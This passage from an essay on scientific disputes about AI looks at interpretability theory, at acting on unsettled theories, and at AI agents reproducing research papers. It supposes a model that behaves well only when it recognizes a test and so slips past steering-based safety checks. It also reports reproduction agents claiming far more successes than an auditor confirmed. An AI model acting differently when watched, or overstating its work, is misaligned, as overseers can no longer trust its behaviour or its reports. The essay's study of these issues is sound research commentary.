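The older disputes give both sides some support. Practical comparisons exposed the weaknesses of SAEs within months, whereas years of work on better approximations might not have. But the practical success of batch normalization also protected a false explanation of why it works. The DeepMind team points out that a proxy task can be a prediction that follows from the theory. Such a task is a much better test of whether an explanation is true.

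*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that developers of smarter-than-human AI will at some point have to rely on a theory in a situation they couldn't test beforehand. An AI that really could seize power is in a different situation from one in a laboratory, and only a theory connects the two. Even Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries, would give the wrong answer for a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. By the essay's demanding standard, researchers who understand a trained network should be able to write small programs by hand that do what parts of it do, or identify its strange failures before seeing them.

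The essay predicts that better understanding will make AI more powerful before it makes AI safe, so it doesn't recommend waiting for such a theory while AI development continues. One commenter objected that theory seldom comes first in science. The Wright brothers found that much of the accepted theory of flight was wrong, and they got better data by building gliders. The information bottleneck is another reason for caution about starting from theory, because its account of training was wrong even though its mathematics was sound.

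Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, distrusts the mechanistic program as a whole and called it a "misguided quest" in a 2025 article. In a comment on the DeepMind post, he wrote that he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems because of his doubts, and that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". His early skepticism deserves some credit as a prediction, though it was vague. But the failures so far concern particular tools and claims, and researchers within the program found many of them.

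### Acting before a dispute is over

Odds of 16 to 1 leave about a 6% chance that the theory is an artifact. That risk is acceptable when choosing the next experiment, but not when switching off the only safeguard on a dangerous model.

People can reasonably use a young theory to guide decisions if they can reverse those decisions and check the results without relying on the theory. For example, they can use it to choose what to study, or to justify adding a monitor to a system that already has others. Nanda took a similar view in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He thought picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as developers combine interpretability with other techniques that fill the gaps.

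A young theory shouldn't be the only reason to declare a model safe, drop other tests, or write one way of measuring safety into law, because an error might stay hidden until it did serious harm. How much harm an error does depends on how the tool is used. Anthropic used steering to look for misbehavior that its tests had missed, so a mistake about what the steering direction meant would mostly have wasted investigators' time. But suppose the misbehavior rate had stayed at 0% under steering and a company had taken this as proof of safety. If the direction captured only part of the model's ability to recognize tests, the company could have released a model that behaved well only when it recognized that it was being tested.

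Dismissing a true theory also does harm, and even a flawed theory can be worth pursuing. Engineers who gave up on flatness in 2017 would have missed the training methods that researchers later based on it.

*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong et al., 2026) measures the tradeoff between adopting harmful ideas and rejecting helpful ones, using AI agents that turn machine learning ideas into programs. A rule that always adopted the idea with the best average score picked a harmful one on 6 of 18 tasks. When the rule could also keep the existing method, harmful choices fell to 3, but it rejected a helpful idea on 5 tasks. With programs from agents that had more freedom, this option reduced harmful choices from 4 to 2 but missed 3 helpful ideas. Which rule is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a theory merely needs more testing, it is usually worth continuing a small effort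 on it, in case rejecting it would be wrong.

### Whether AI agents will speed things up

AI agents can already check papers at a scale human critics never could. In summer 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 ICML papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the agents verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and falsified or contested at least one in 23%.

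The event also produced many errors. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers disproved some of the claimed falsifications. One entry, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, claimed to test a method for processing long texts but instead gave ten math problems to an unrelated model. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organizers read the winning entries themselves before confirming any prizes.

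In a more controlled test, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27% without the weights and 15% without the code. The agents claimed 128 successes in total, but a separate AI auditor confirmed only 73. Failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents mostly gave up early. The most common mistake was to write the method from scratch and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers.

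The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and the best current agents would probably do better than those tested. Still, if an agent fails to reproduce most papers when there is no code, its failure to reproduce a particular paper is weak evidence that the paper is wrong.

Checking one result is also much cheaper than checking a whole paper. Each attempt in *RECLAIM* cost about $12. SAI, a venture co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, used agents to rerun 105 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks. The median full reproduction cost about $8,900, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only 8 of the papers. The others often fell short because code was broken or files were missing.

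Agents are more dependable when they compare a paper with its code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues describe an agent that reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers. Machine learning researchers examined 120 of these and judged only 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a similar tool that runs the code behind mechanistic interpretability studies. Across 30 studies, it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

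A reproduced result may not support the idea behind it. Ning and colleagues had agents make 3,048 attempts to implement ideas for classifying rows of data, across 31 tasks. In the 18 follow-up tasks, the programs that scored best in development beat the existing method by an average of 0.48 or 0.80 percentage points, depending on how much freedom the agents had. New programs based on the same ideas gained only 0.10 or 0.35 points. The size of this effect is uncertain because a few tasks accounted for much of the difference and the follow-up used a single family of language models, but a good score is still better evidence for a particular program than for the idea it implements.

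Another risk with mechanistic theories is that the agent already knows the published answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 explain the roles of components in language models. Its explanations seemed to match six published analyses fairly well, but Claude showed signs of having memorized at least one of them and could guess others from superficial clues. If an agent would repeat the published explanation whether or not it was true, the ratio in the odds formula is 1, and the agent's agreement is not evidence that the explanation is true.

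The same agent also raised a legitimate doubt about earlier work, which had described one component as attending to the previous piece of text. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. In a wider check by Haklay and colleagues, the component gave the previous piece the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest test of agents as critics. Over twelve weeks, agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Agents that read only the text of a paper often repeated an objection after the authors had dealt with it. Running code worked much better: when one editor turned the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion.

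The agents were much worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a human reviewer similarly criticized an agent for concluding that a model contained no useful internal signal after the few it tried had failed. Agents that reason this way could produce large numbers of false refutations. Because many of them run on the same families of models, they also share blind spots, so agreement among a hundred agents is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent tests.

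Agents will therefore probably shorten the time to a first challenge more than the time to agreement. They can change an estimator or run an untrained control within days, and in several of the older disputes nobody had yet run those experiments. Researchers took years to work out what remained of a claim, mainly because they disagreed about what the measurements meant, and agents are still weakest at interpreting measurements. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind among agents. In its population of ten thousand AI researchers, one laboratory announced a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30% less compute, and the laboratories that tested it don't yet agree on whether it works.
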